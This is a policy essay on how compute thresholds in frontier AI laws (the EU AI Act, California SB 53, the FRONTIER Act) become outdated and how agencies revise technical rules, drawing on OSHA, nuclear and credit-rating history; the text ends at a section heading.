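Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as the model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain how to estimate the computation this takes. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The result is a simple formula for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token:

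**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Two models that Meta released in 2024 fall on either side of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Its training passed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. A more detailed calculation raises the compute estimate for this model by only about 6%.

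A regulator can check such an estimate by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Meta trained the larger model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice, chips achieve 20–60% of their peak. At 40%, this cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because developers don't have to reveal a model's design or the size of its dataset.

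Deciding what counts as training is harder. For example, developers often train a model on text that another model has written. Generating that text does not change the new model's parameters, which is a reason to exclude the compute it uses, but a recital in the AI Act includes it. A regulator can therefore alter how many models a threshold covers by redefining training, without changing the number.

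Compute has several practical advantages as a trigger. Developers can estimate it before training begins, while tests for dangerous abilities require an existing model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can help check it. Using more compute costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. Erben and colleagues accept that this relationship is imperfect and getting weaker, but they think every other measure available before release is worse.

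### Catching too many models

By mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Its list includes Inflection-2, at almost exactly 10²⁵, and the French model Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of about 2.2 on average, which could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

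Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, they forecast 45 to 148. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold each year, then divided the training portion among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

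These are not forecasts of how many models the laws will cover, because some models will never go on sale in Europe and companies that modify a model might bring others under the laws. Forecasts are also very uncertain. Erben and colleagues estimated how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

A relative threshold would cover a much steadier number of new models each year. If a law covered only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far, it would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025. Only six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure reach it.

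But a relative threshold makes planning harder for developers, because their duties can depend on how much computation a rival uses. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading laboratories could time their disclosures to change the threshold.

Raising a fixed threshold once helps only briefly. The compute used for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold each year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, less than two years after a similar number passed 10²⁵. Its median projection for the start of 2030 is more than 200. The American states will therefore face the same problem soon after the EU, although their $500 million revenue test keeps the heavier duties off smaller companies.

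The number of companies matters as well as the number of models, because extending an existing safety framework to another model takes less work than writing a first one. The chairs of the code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) contrasts that range with the 33 models above the threshold. But those models came from only 12 developers, so in mid-2025 the threshold covered roughly as many companies as the chairs had intended. Some of those developers were well behind the leaders, and the chairs wanted the duties to apply only at the frontier, but the mismatch was still smaller than the comparison between models and providers suggests.

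### Missing capable models

A fixed threshold also misses models that become highly capable with less training computation. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given result. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to produce those answers, but not the computation used to train the larger model, so the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability while staying far below the threshold.

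*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which typically uses less than 1% of the computation of the original training. If the original model was under the threshold, the improved version will usually stay under it.

Models can also improve by using more computation when they answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model that answers immediately might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to acquire some ability, while one that reasons at length or compares many attempts might need only 10²⁴. Even a careful measure of training compute would miss this difference. Ball and Ramakrishnan cited OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model trained with well below 10²⁶ FLOP, in their argument against SB 1047. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini and its successors o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below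 10²⁵ too, so the EU's lower threshold would not have covered them either.

Raising a threshold makes this problem worse, and lowering it covers more old and unremarkable models. People who agree that the threshold is out of date can disagree about which way to move it. Erben and colleagues think better algorithms are a reason to lower it. They see two reasons to raise it: society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI, and regulators' limited staff.

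They themselves recommend 10²⁶, reviewed twice a year, so that the threshold covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On this view, regulators learn about a new danger from the leading models and can respond by other means once smaller ones catch up. This depends on those other means existing. Someone who could build a weapon with the best model of 2026 could build it with an equally capable small model in 2028, and a law that covered only the largest models would not apply to the small one.

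### Who can change the number

The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission first consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. The process could be finished in about half a year.

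The article's weak point is the phrase "when necessary", because it sets no review date and does not define what would make a change necessary. The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population changes by 5%, the Commission must adjust the number to restore that proportion. A similar rule for AI could require a new threshold whenever the largest training run has grown tenfold.

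By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The legislature can ignore this advice, and changing the definitions would require both houses to pass a bill and the governor to sign it. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the first recommendation. By then the largest training runs might use four or five times as much compute as a year earlier.

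New York's new office can add reporting duties by rule, but the threshold is in the statute, so changing it takes a new law. Changing the threshold in Illinois also takes a new law, and the state emergency management agency's yearly reports to the legislature don't begin until 2029.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let an official raise its thresholds by rule but not lower them.

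| Law | Who can change the number | New statute needed? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | Legislature and governor, with yearly agency advice | Yes | Up or down |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature and governor | Yes | Up or down |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature and governor, with agency reports from 2029 | Yes | Up or down |
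| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, from 2027 | No | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal official | Only to lower it | Up only, by rule |

The FRONTIER Act's one-way power would prevent an official from extending the law to small developers without a vote in Congress. It would work well if the threshold caught too many models, but if capable models started to appear below the threshold, only Congress could bring them under the law. The bill would therefore make the threshold easier to loosen than to tighten, and companies already have more reason to demand loosening.

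### What happened to the EU's figure

On 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the code, the chairs of the code's safety chapter said the 10²⁵ threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed but would soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to use its powers to fix this by updating the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest it, looking for criteria other than compute, or announcing that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that they wanted the threshold raised.

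According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted the same thing, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

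In October, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, announced the study, in which Erben and colleagues recommended a new threshold of 10²⁶. They were outside experts, and their advice did not bind the Commission.

By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Digital Omnibus then amended much of the AI Act but did not change the threshold. The text of Article 51 consolidated on 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus changes, still sets it at 10²⁵. Ansari listed this as the threshold in force in September, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December.

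This is surprising if rules stay in place because the procedure for changing them is difficult. The Omnibus needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council, yet it was in force just over eight months after the Commission proposed it. A new threshold needed only the Commission's decision and the absence of an objection. Two of the largest member states supported it, and it would have relaxed the law for many companies, which is usually easier than tightening it.

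Part of the reason is probably that the threshold had no deadline like the one that sped up the Omnibus. The Commission also left the threshold out of the Omnibus, the one bill that had to pass on time. And until August 2026 the Commission could not enforce the duties on frontier models, so a threshold that covered too many models cost companies relatively little.

It is too early to call this lock-in. The Commission knew of an alternative threshold, 10²⁶, but it is not clearly better. It would have excluded nearly every model for which Epoch AI had an estimate in mid-2025, leaving only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and would not have addressed small reasoning models. Waiting another year might have been reasonable. The episode still shows that the power to revise a rule does not guarantee that it will be revised, even when the change is small and has influential supporters. In the worked example,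 a delegated power would raise both *u* and *r* on paper, but the actual increase would be smaller than a legislator looking only at the procedure would expect.

### Can case-by-case decisions make up for a bad number?

Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", and the EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has them unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In principle, the Commission can therefore correct for a threshold that covers too many models or too few.

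A provider that wants an exemption must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. It can then argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Erben and colleagues point out that this is difficult before training, when there is no model to examine, although a provider could compare its plans with existing models. The word "exceptionally" would also fit poorly if most models above the threshold were ordinary. If 150 of 165 models deserved exemptions, the Commission would have to handle 150 separate cases when it could have raised the threshold instead.

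The Commission has few people to do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in late July. The code's chairs had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. The Commission could instead ignore the less advanced models, as the chairs suggested when they asked for enforcement priorities. That would be quick, but the companies would still have the legal duties, and a later Commission could reverse the decision.

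Designation is difficult because a provider below the threshold, unlike one above it, does not have to identify itself, so the Commission has to notice the model on its own. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act are broad enough to cover a small but capable model, since they include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. But the Commission needs evidence about the specific model, and the provider can challenge its decision in court. The panel that can send alerts has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting by July 2026, according to a Commission announcement reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission therefore could not rely on the panel's alerts for most of the period in which people were debating the threshold.

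These powers still make an outdated threshold less harmful in Europe than in California, where SB 53 doesn't cover a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable it is. They seem most useful for a few unusual models each year, but a large and growing mismatch between the threshold and model capabilities would require a new threshold.

### Triggers other than compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, whatever the size of any one model. They argue that many risks depend on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them before release. This spending threshold would easily have covered o1-mini, because OpenAI was one of the largest spenders. It would also be harder to avoid through distillation or run-time reasoning,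 since the company would have to pay for the research in either case.

A spending threshold would also become outdated, though probably more slowly. Epoch AI found that the cost of the hardware for the largest training run had been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, the cost grows tenfold in about two years, compared with a year and a half for computation. The number of companies above the threshold should also grow more slowly than the number of models, because a company counts only once however many models it releases.

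The main weakness of a spending rule is that it could miss a small company that copies a leading model's abilities through distillation. Such a company may have a dangerous model long before it has a large research budget. The rule also has to separate frontier AI research from a large technology company's other spending, and companies would have a reason to label their spending to stay below the threshold. The revenue test in the state laws avoids this accounting problem, but it misses well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

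Capability would be the most direct trigger, and it is already the formal one under the AI Act. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. But a capability threshold needs a test, and tests of frontier models have become outdated within months. Regulators would also lose the early notice that a compute threshold gives them. A developer that wanted to avoid being covered by the law would have a reason not to elicit a model's full abilities in testing.

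The number of users is easier to count, and Annex XIII already uses it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. A user threshold works for harms that grow with use, such as a fault that affects thousands of companies at once, but it works badly for a model that could help one person build a weapon or one that only its developer uses. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Under a user threshold, that restriction would have counted as a sign of low risk.

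Combining compute with other triggers seems better than replacing it, because each trigger would cover companies or models that the others miss. A law could cover every company above a spending threshold, use compute to find large models from other developers, and let a regulator designate other models based on evidence of their abilities. This combination would also be more complicated to update, and the EU has not yet updated even its compute threshold.

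### What would settle the dispute

The clearest evidence of whether the threshold is locked in would be the Commission's behaviour now that it can enforce the duties. If companies begin to face significant costs because the threshold is outdated, and the Commission responds with a delegated act within a year or so, it will look as though the update was delayed because it was a low priority. If dozens of ordinary models remain covered and the Commission does not act, the case for lock-in will be much stronger. A decision to designate a capable model below the 10²⁵ threshold would be even more informative, because it would show that the Commission can extend the duties to a company that would rather avoid them.

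California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. If it recommends a change and the legislature passes one that year, California's law, which can be revised only by a new statute, will have proved easier to revise than one that doesn't need a new statute. The direction of the change will also matter. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would mainly relieve companies of duties, while adding a way to cover efficient reasoning models would show that legislators can correct errors that companies have little reason to report.

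## How easily agencies can rewrite technical rules

A compute threshold is a single number, but rules on how to test a frontier model or audit its developer would fill many pages. Legislators would probably leave the details to an agency because it can amend its own rules without a new statute. Many American legal scholars doubt that agencies can do this quickly. They call rulemaking ossified, meaning that procedure and litigation have slowed it so much that old rules stay in force by default.

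### From proposal to final rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic method for making rules, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down. Amending or repealing a rule normally takes the same steps as making one.

Presidents, Congress and the courts have since added many more steps. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) describes the full process at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work. OSHA first has to show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to comply and can afford to do so. Its staff visit worksites to check this, usually only where the employer agrees. If they want to survey an industry, they need at least a year to design the survey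 and get White House approval. OSHA then estimates costs and benefits, consults small businesses if the rule would affect many of them, and sends the draft to the White House for review.

OSHA publishes the proposal only after these steps. It then holds public hearings, where opponents may cross-examine witnesses, and reviews the comments. OSHA sends the final version back to the White House before publishing it.

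Agencies do much of this work because they expect a lawsuit. Since the 1970s, courts have taken a "hard look" at new rules, requiring detailed reasons and a discussion of the alternatives. Courts may also reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, explains that an agency must therefore nearly finish a major rule before the public sees it, and that the proposal often runs to hundreds of pages. If a new kind of AI model appeared during the comment period, an agency that wanted to cover it might have to publish a second proposal and start again.

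### The ossification thesis

E. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, first used the word "ossification" for this at a conference in 1990. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) made it a standard term. McGarity argued that the added requirements led agencies to regulate late, abandon proposals or not regulate at all. Some agencies turned to other methods that gave the public less say.

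The best-known example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which Congress created in 1966 to make carmakers adopt safety technology they would not have chosen. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found in the 1980s that NHTSA had lost six of its twelve court cases over rules, but only one over a recall. By then it had largely given up writing rules and was recalling defective cars instead.

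In their later paper, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst call the years from 1987 to 2002 an "Ice Age" of rulemaking. NHTSA then began issuing rules again, but most of them required technology that carmakers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst see this as an agency adapting to survive. The adaptation seems to have had a drawback, since they find no demonstrable effect of recalls on overall road safety. They acknowledge that others read the record differently. Coglianese, for example, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the data do not support a slowdown in rules or a surge in recalls.

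### Reactors, workplace air and headlamps

In the early 1970s, US nuclear regulators had to decide whether a reactor would survive a broken cooling pipe. Emergency pumps would flood the core, but nobody had tested this at full scale. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission required that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in such an accident. It prescribed how to calculate the temperature in Appendix K to its licensing rules. Operators had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, and that the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 standard predicted.

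The commission deliberately made these assumptions pessimistic, which was sensible when engineers knew so little. More than a decade of experiments followed. In 1979 engineers published a more precise standard for the leftover heat, but Appendix K still required the 1971 figures plus 20%. In 1983 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing, began accepting a hybrid method that used realistic calculations wherever Appendix K allowed them. The NRC amended the rule in September 1988 to permit realistic calculations throughout, if operators accounted for the uncertainty.

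Procedure was only partly responsible for those 14 years, because the NRC also needed the results of the experiments. The next delay was harder to justify. In 2005 the NRC proposed easing the requirements for the largest pipe breaks, which it considered very unlikely. It published a second proposal in 2009, and its staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2010. The staff withdrew the draft in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. A much narrower change succeeded in 2000, when the NRC stopped requiring plants with more accurate instruments to assume the full extra 2% of power.

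OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air have lasted even longer. Congress gave the new agency two years to adopt existing standards without taking comments, and in 1971 OSHA adopted limits for about 400 substances. Most came from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. The association has regularly updated its list, but ChemDAQ (2012), which makes gas monitors, noted that most of OSHA's limits were still the original ones.

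OSHA had tried to update its 1971 limits on workplace chemical exposure all at once. It began in October 1987 and issued the rule in January 1989, and those 15 months made it the fastest of the 58 major standards in GAO's study. The rule tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones, and OSHA estimated that it would prevent 683 deaths a year. Industry groups sued over limits they thought too strict, and unions sued over limits they thought too weak. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, which brought the 1971 limits back into force. The judges held that OSHA had to show, for each substance, that the old limit left a significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new one.

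OSHA's chemical exposure limits are close to a pure case of lock-in. The agency itself tells employers that many of them are outdated and inadequate, and better limits have existed for decades. Updating them is hard because a court would demand evidence for each of several hundred substances.

The third case is a rule change that almost nobody had reason to fear, because it allowed carmakers to fit adaptive headlamps without requiring them to. These headlamps leave the high beams on but dim the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. European and Japanese drivers already had them in 2013, when Toyota asked NHTSA to allow them. The American standard recognised only separate high and low beams. NHTSA proposed a change in October 2018, and in November 2021 Congress ordered it to finish within two years. It issued the final rule in February 2022, almost nine years after Toyota's request.

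Rulemaking procedure obstructed both the stricter limits that OSHA wanted and the greater freedom that reactor operators and carmakers wanted. In the worked example, this procedure lowers both *u* and *r*.

OSHA is unusually slow to issue rules. GAO found that the 58 standards it issued from 1981 to 2010 took an average of 93 months, 39 of them after the proposal. According to The Washington Times (2012), auditors said OSHA's process took about 50% longer than EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. At that ratio, an EPA rule would still take about five years.

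### Evidence that agencies do finish rules

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covers all of the nearly 2,800 notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed from 1950 to 1990, whereas case studies tend to focus on rules that went badly. It compares the rules proposed before 1976 with later ones, which faced stricter courts and more White House review.

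The department took longer to finish rules in the later period, but not dramatically longer. Of the rules it completed, it finished about 90% within a year of the proposal in the early period and about 65% in the later one, when reaching 90% took two years. It completed 88–89% of its proposals in both periods, and from 1976 it issued over 50% more rules a year than before.

Pierce praised the data but objected that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred a year that the White House classes as economically significant. The Interior data give his argument some support. The department's wildlife service finished slightly less than 60% of its endangered species rules, which are often controversial, within a year, compared with nearly all its other rules. But an earlier study by Yackee and Yackee, which covered non-routine rules from every federal agency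 over nearly two decades, also cast doubt on ossification, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal.

Pierce also objected that the Yackees left out the time agencies spend preparing a proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution found that the agency spent four years on average preparing the proposal and another year and a half finishing the rule. Pierce suggested that most of the Interior rules may have taken six to eight years. That estimate seems too high, because a minor change to a hunting rule should need much less preparation than a limit on industrial pollution.

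A more serious gap is the rules that an agency wanted but never proposed. If officials drop an idea because they expect to lose in court, the agency's completion rate does not fall. Yackee and Yackee say they could not test for this. Combustible dust is one such case. After several fatal explosions, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA write a rule. Two years later, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. OSHA never proposed a rule and dropped the project in 2017, so a dataset that starts with proposals would not include it.

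For frontier AI, how often agencies revise their rules may matter more than how fast they write them. Wagner, West and colleagues followed 183 rules from EPA, OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission in *Dynamic Rulemaking*. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once and made 462 revisions in all. Some revisions were trivial, such as changing "of" to "or" in a table, but others changed what companies had to do. EPA had revised nearly 90% of its rules, while the other two had revised a little over half of theirs.

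The sample included 21 EPA rules on how to test chemicals for toxicity, which are the closest parallel to tests of AI models. EPA had revised all of them. Nearly three-quarters of these revisions came from informal negotiations with manufacturers. EPA confirmed those revisions by letter and published them later, generally without explaining them. One revision approved a single six-hour exposure in a test on mice.

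Agencies can therefore update test methods easily when the companies that must run the tests agree. This would help with an AI test that had become useless or unsafe, but less with one that had become too easy, because developers would be happy to keep it. Wagner and colleagues warn that informal revision may favour well-organised groups over the wider public.

Even the Interior Department's pace would be slow for AI. It took two years to finish 90% of its rules, and at recent growth rates, the largest training runs would use at least 16 times as much computation after that time.

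### Three AI rules in 180 days

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would demand much faster work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules, all through notice and comment:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
- licensing rules for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would judge whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk acceptably low
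- criteria for deciding which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger further duties

| Rules | Before the proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 (average) | 54 months | 39 months | 93 months |
| OSHA standards with a timetable from Congress or a court (average) | – | – | 55 months |
| EPA toxic air pollution rules (average) | 48 months | 18 months | 66 months |
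| Adaptive headlamps | 66 months | 40 months | 107 months |
| FRONTIER Act rules (deadline) | – | – | 6 months |

White House review can take up to 90 days before the proposal and another 90 before the final rule, and a standing executive order directs agencies to allow at least 60 days for comments in most cases. Together, these steps could take 240 days. Officials could shorten all of them, but they would have only 180 days to complete them, set up a new office, hire its staff and write the rules.

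Deadlines have a mixed record. EPA has missed most of its deadlines under the Clean Air Act. But when Congress or a court set a timetable for an OSHA standard, as happened with nine of them, the agency took about half as long as it did on the rest.

In a law of 28 October 1992, Congress gave OSHA 180 days to issue a rule on lead exposure in construction, and OSHA published one 188 days later. OSHA could act that quickly because Congress had told it which existing guidelines to match and let it skip notice and comment. Congress intended the rule as a stopgap, yet it was still in force 30 years later. The FRONTIER Act requires notice and comment for every rule, so the Under Secretary could not skip that step.

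Negotiating the proposal with affected groups beforehand can also save time. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes a rule on training truck drivers that took only nine months to go from proposal to final version, or almost two years including the negotiations.

Delays in rulemaking would affect some parts of the FRONTIER Act more than others. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor a year after enactment even if the rules were late, because the bill itself lists what a framework must cover. But the Under Secretary could not license verification organisations before writing the licensing rules, so the strictest part of the law would wait. Until then, the federal regime would look much like Illinois's. The bill's rulemaking section sets no penalty for missing the deadlines, but Congress could add a fallback like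 the landfill ban in the 1984 waste law.

### After Loper Bright

Courts would also be less willing to accept the new agency's reading of the law than they once were. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to the agency's expertise.

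The end of *Chevron* deference could make technical statutes more rigid. Under *Chevron*, an agency could reinterpret an unclear term as technology changed. Now, once the courts have settled on the best reading, an agency that wants a different one generally needs Congress to amend the law. For example, the FRONTIER Act counts the computation used in a model's original training run and in later modifications, but its definition does not mention the computation used to generate training text. If the courts read the definition as excluding that computation, the agency could not include it later, even if developers had begun using much of their computation to generate data.

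*Loper Bright* matters less where Congress clearly gives an agency discretion, because courts must respect that choice within its limits. The FRONTIER Act gives such discretion in several places. The Under Secretary would revise the requirements for safety frameworks as he or she "determines to be necessary or appropriate", and could raise a coverage threshold to whatever level he or she "determines is best calculated" to cover the dangerous developers. Judges could still strike down a badly explained decision, but they would have little basis for substituting their own. The greater danger is in the technical terms that the bill itself defines.

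### Ways around rulemaking

Agencies can publish guidance and change it whenever they like, usually without taking public comments, but companies can ignore it because it is not binding. A statute can indirectly give guidance some force. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a developer's framework to explain how it incorporates widely accepted standards and best practices. If NIST, the government's standards institute, published better ways to test models, developers would have to take a public position on them.

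Copying a private standard into a binding rule is less promising, because federal rules normally refer to a particular edition. OSHA's rules draw on about 200 industry standards, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them. A rule could instead automatically follow a private body's latest judgement, as financial rules did with credit ratings, but the regulator would then have to trust that body.

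The bill's licensing system is meant to avoid both problems. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Tests could then change without a new rule, as long as officials were willing to revoke licences and defend those decisions in court.

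Congress could also create a broad duty and let officials apply it case by case. US employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and in 2009 OSHA used this duty to cite a large retailer after holiday crowds crushed a worker to death. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an individual model for 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

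NHTSA's history suggests that an agency that can issue both general rules and individual orders may come to rely on the orders, because rules are harder to defend. That would be a bad outcome for frontier AI, because an emergency order can stop one model when danger is already imminent, while a general rule could make every developer look for the danger earlier.

The Commerce Department can already rewrite some AI rules within months, because export controls are exempt from notice and comment. In January 2025 it issued a rule that restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable models. In May, under a new president, it announced that it would rescind the rule. This speed may lead companies to put off preparing for rules they expect to change. Nielson argues in *Optimal Ossification* that delay itself can be valuable.

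### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could settle much of the argument over ossification by listing every hazard for which an independent body, such as the Chemical Safety Board, had recommended a federal rule, and recording how long the agency took to adopt a rule or give up. This would include the rules that agencies never proposed, as well as the years of preparation before a proposal, which Yackee and Yackee left out.

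New York may provide the first evidence of how easily an agency can rewrite technical rules for frontier AI, once its new office starts making rules under the RAISE Act. The office's first change to a rule will be more informative than its first rule, especially if developers oppose the change.

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the hardest test of the agency's rulemaking will be the licensing rules for verification organisations, because the stakes are high and the affected companies can afford to sue. If the agency finished the rules within a year and they survived the first lawsuit, Congress would have good reason to trust it with other technical details. If the rules took five years, as EPA's rules on toxic air pollution did, the methods they were based on would probably be obsolete before any verifier had a licence.

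## What happened when credit ratings were written into financial law

A rule that follows a private assessor's latest judgement can keep up with events, because the assessor can change its methods without a new rulemaking. American financial regulators relied on credit ratings in this way for nearly 80 years. After the 2008 crisis, Congress ordered them to stop, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took almost 13 years to comply fully.

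### From railroad bonds to bank rules

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full. The usual scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D (Congressional Research Service, *Credit Rating Agencies*, 2024). Debt rated BBB- or higher is called investment grade, and anything lower is called junk.

John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909. Investors paid for the early ratings, but in the 1970s, according to the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, and they still do.

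Bank regulators turned to ratings after the crash of 1929. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (Partnoy 1999) dates the first formal rule to 1931. That year the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid, but made them write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds.

In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined in "recognized rating manuals." If a bond's status was in doubt, at least two manuals had to support the purchase. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed this test.

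Bankers protested that ratings described past performance and would give banks a false sense of security. The Missouri Bankers Association objected to letting private agencies decide what counted as a sound investment. The Comptroller replied that he did not intend to delegate the banks' responsibility to the agencies. But companies now needed a good rating to sell bonds to banks, and they began to seek one before issuing the bonds.

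### How a rating changed a firm's capital

In 1975 the SEC used ratings in its net capital rule, which requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves) to hold enough liquid assets to pay what they owe if they fail. To allow for falling prices, a firm deducts a percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each security it owns. The SEC set a smaller haircut for bonds that at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" rated in their four highest categories (BBB or better).

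Suppose a firm owned $100 million of readily traded bonds from many issuers, all due in seven years. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives these haircuts:

| Bonds | Haircut | Deduction from capital |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 4% | $4 million |
| Corporate, with two investment-grade ratings | 7% | $7 million |
| Corporate, without them | 15% | $15 million |

If the corporate bonds lost their investment-grade ratings, the firm would need another $8 million of capital, even if the bonds' market price had not changed. If that capital cost 10% a year, the ratings would save the firm $800,000 a year, even if no trader believed them.

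The SEC never defined a nationally recognised agency. Its staff accepted the three dominant ones, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and added four more by 2000. Other rules then used the same category. For example, money market funds, which investors use much like bank accounts, could generally buy only securities with very high ratings. By 2010, federal banking and securities law contained 81 references to the approved agencies' ratings, according to a survey cited in GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010). The SEC was responsible for 45, and the other 36 were in banking law.

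### The regulatory licence

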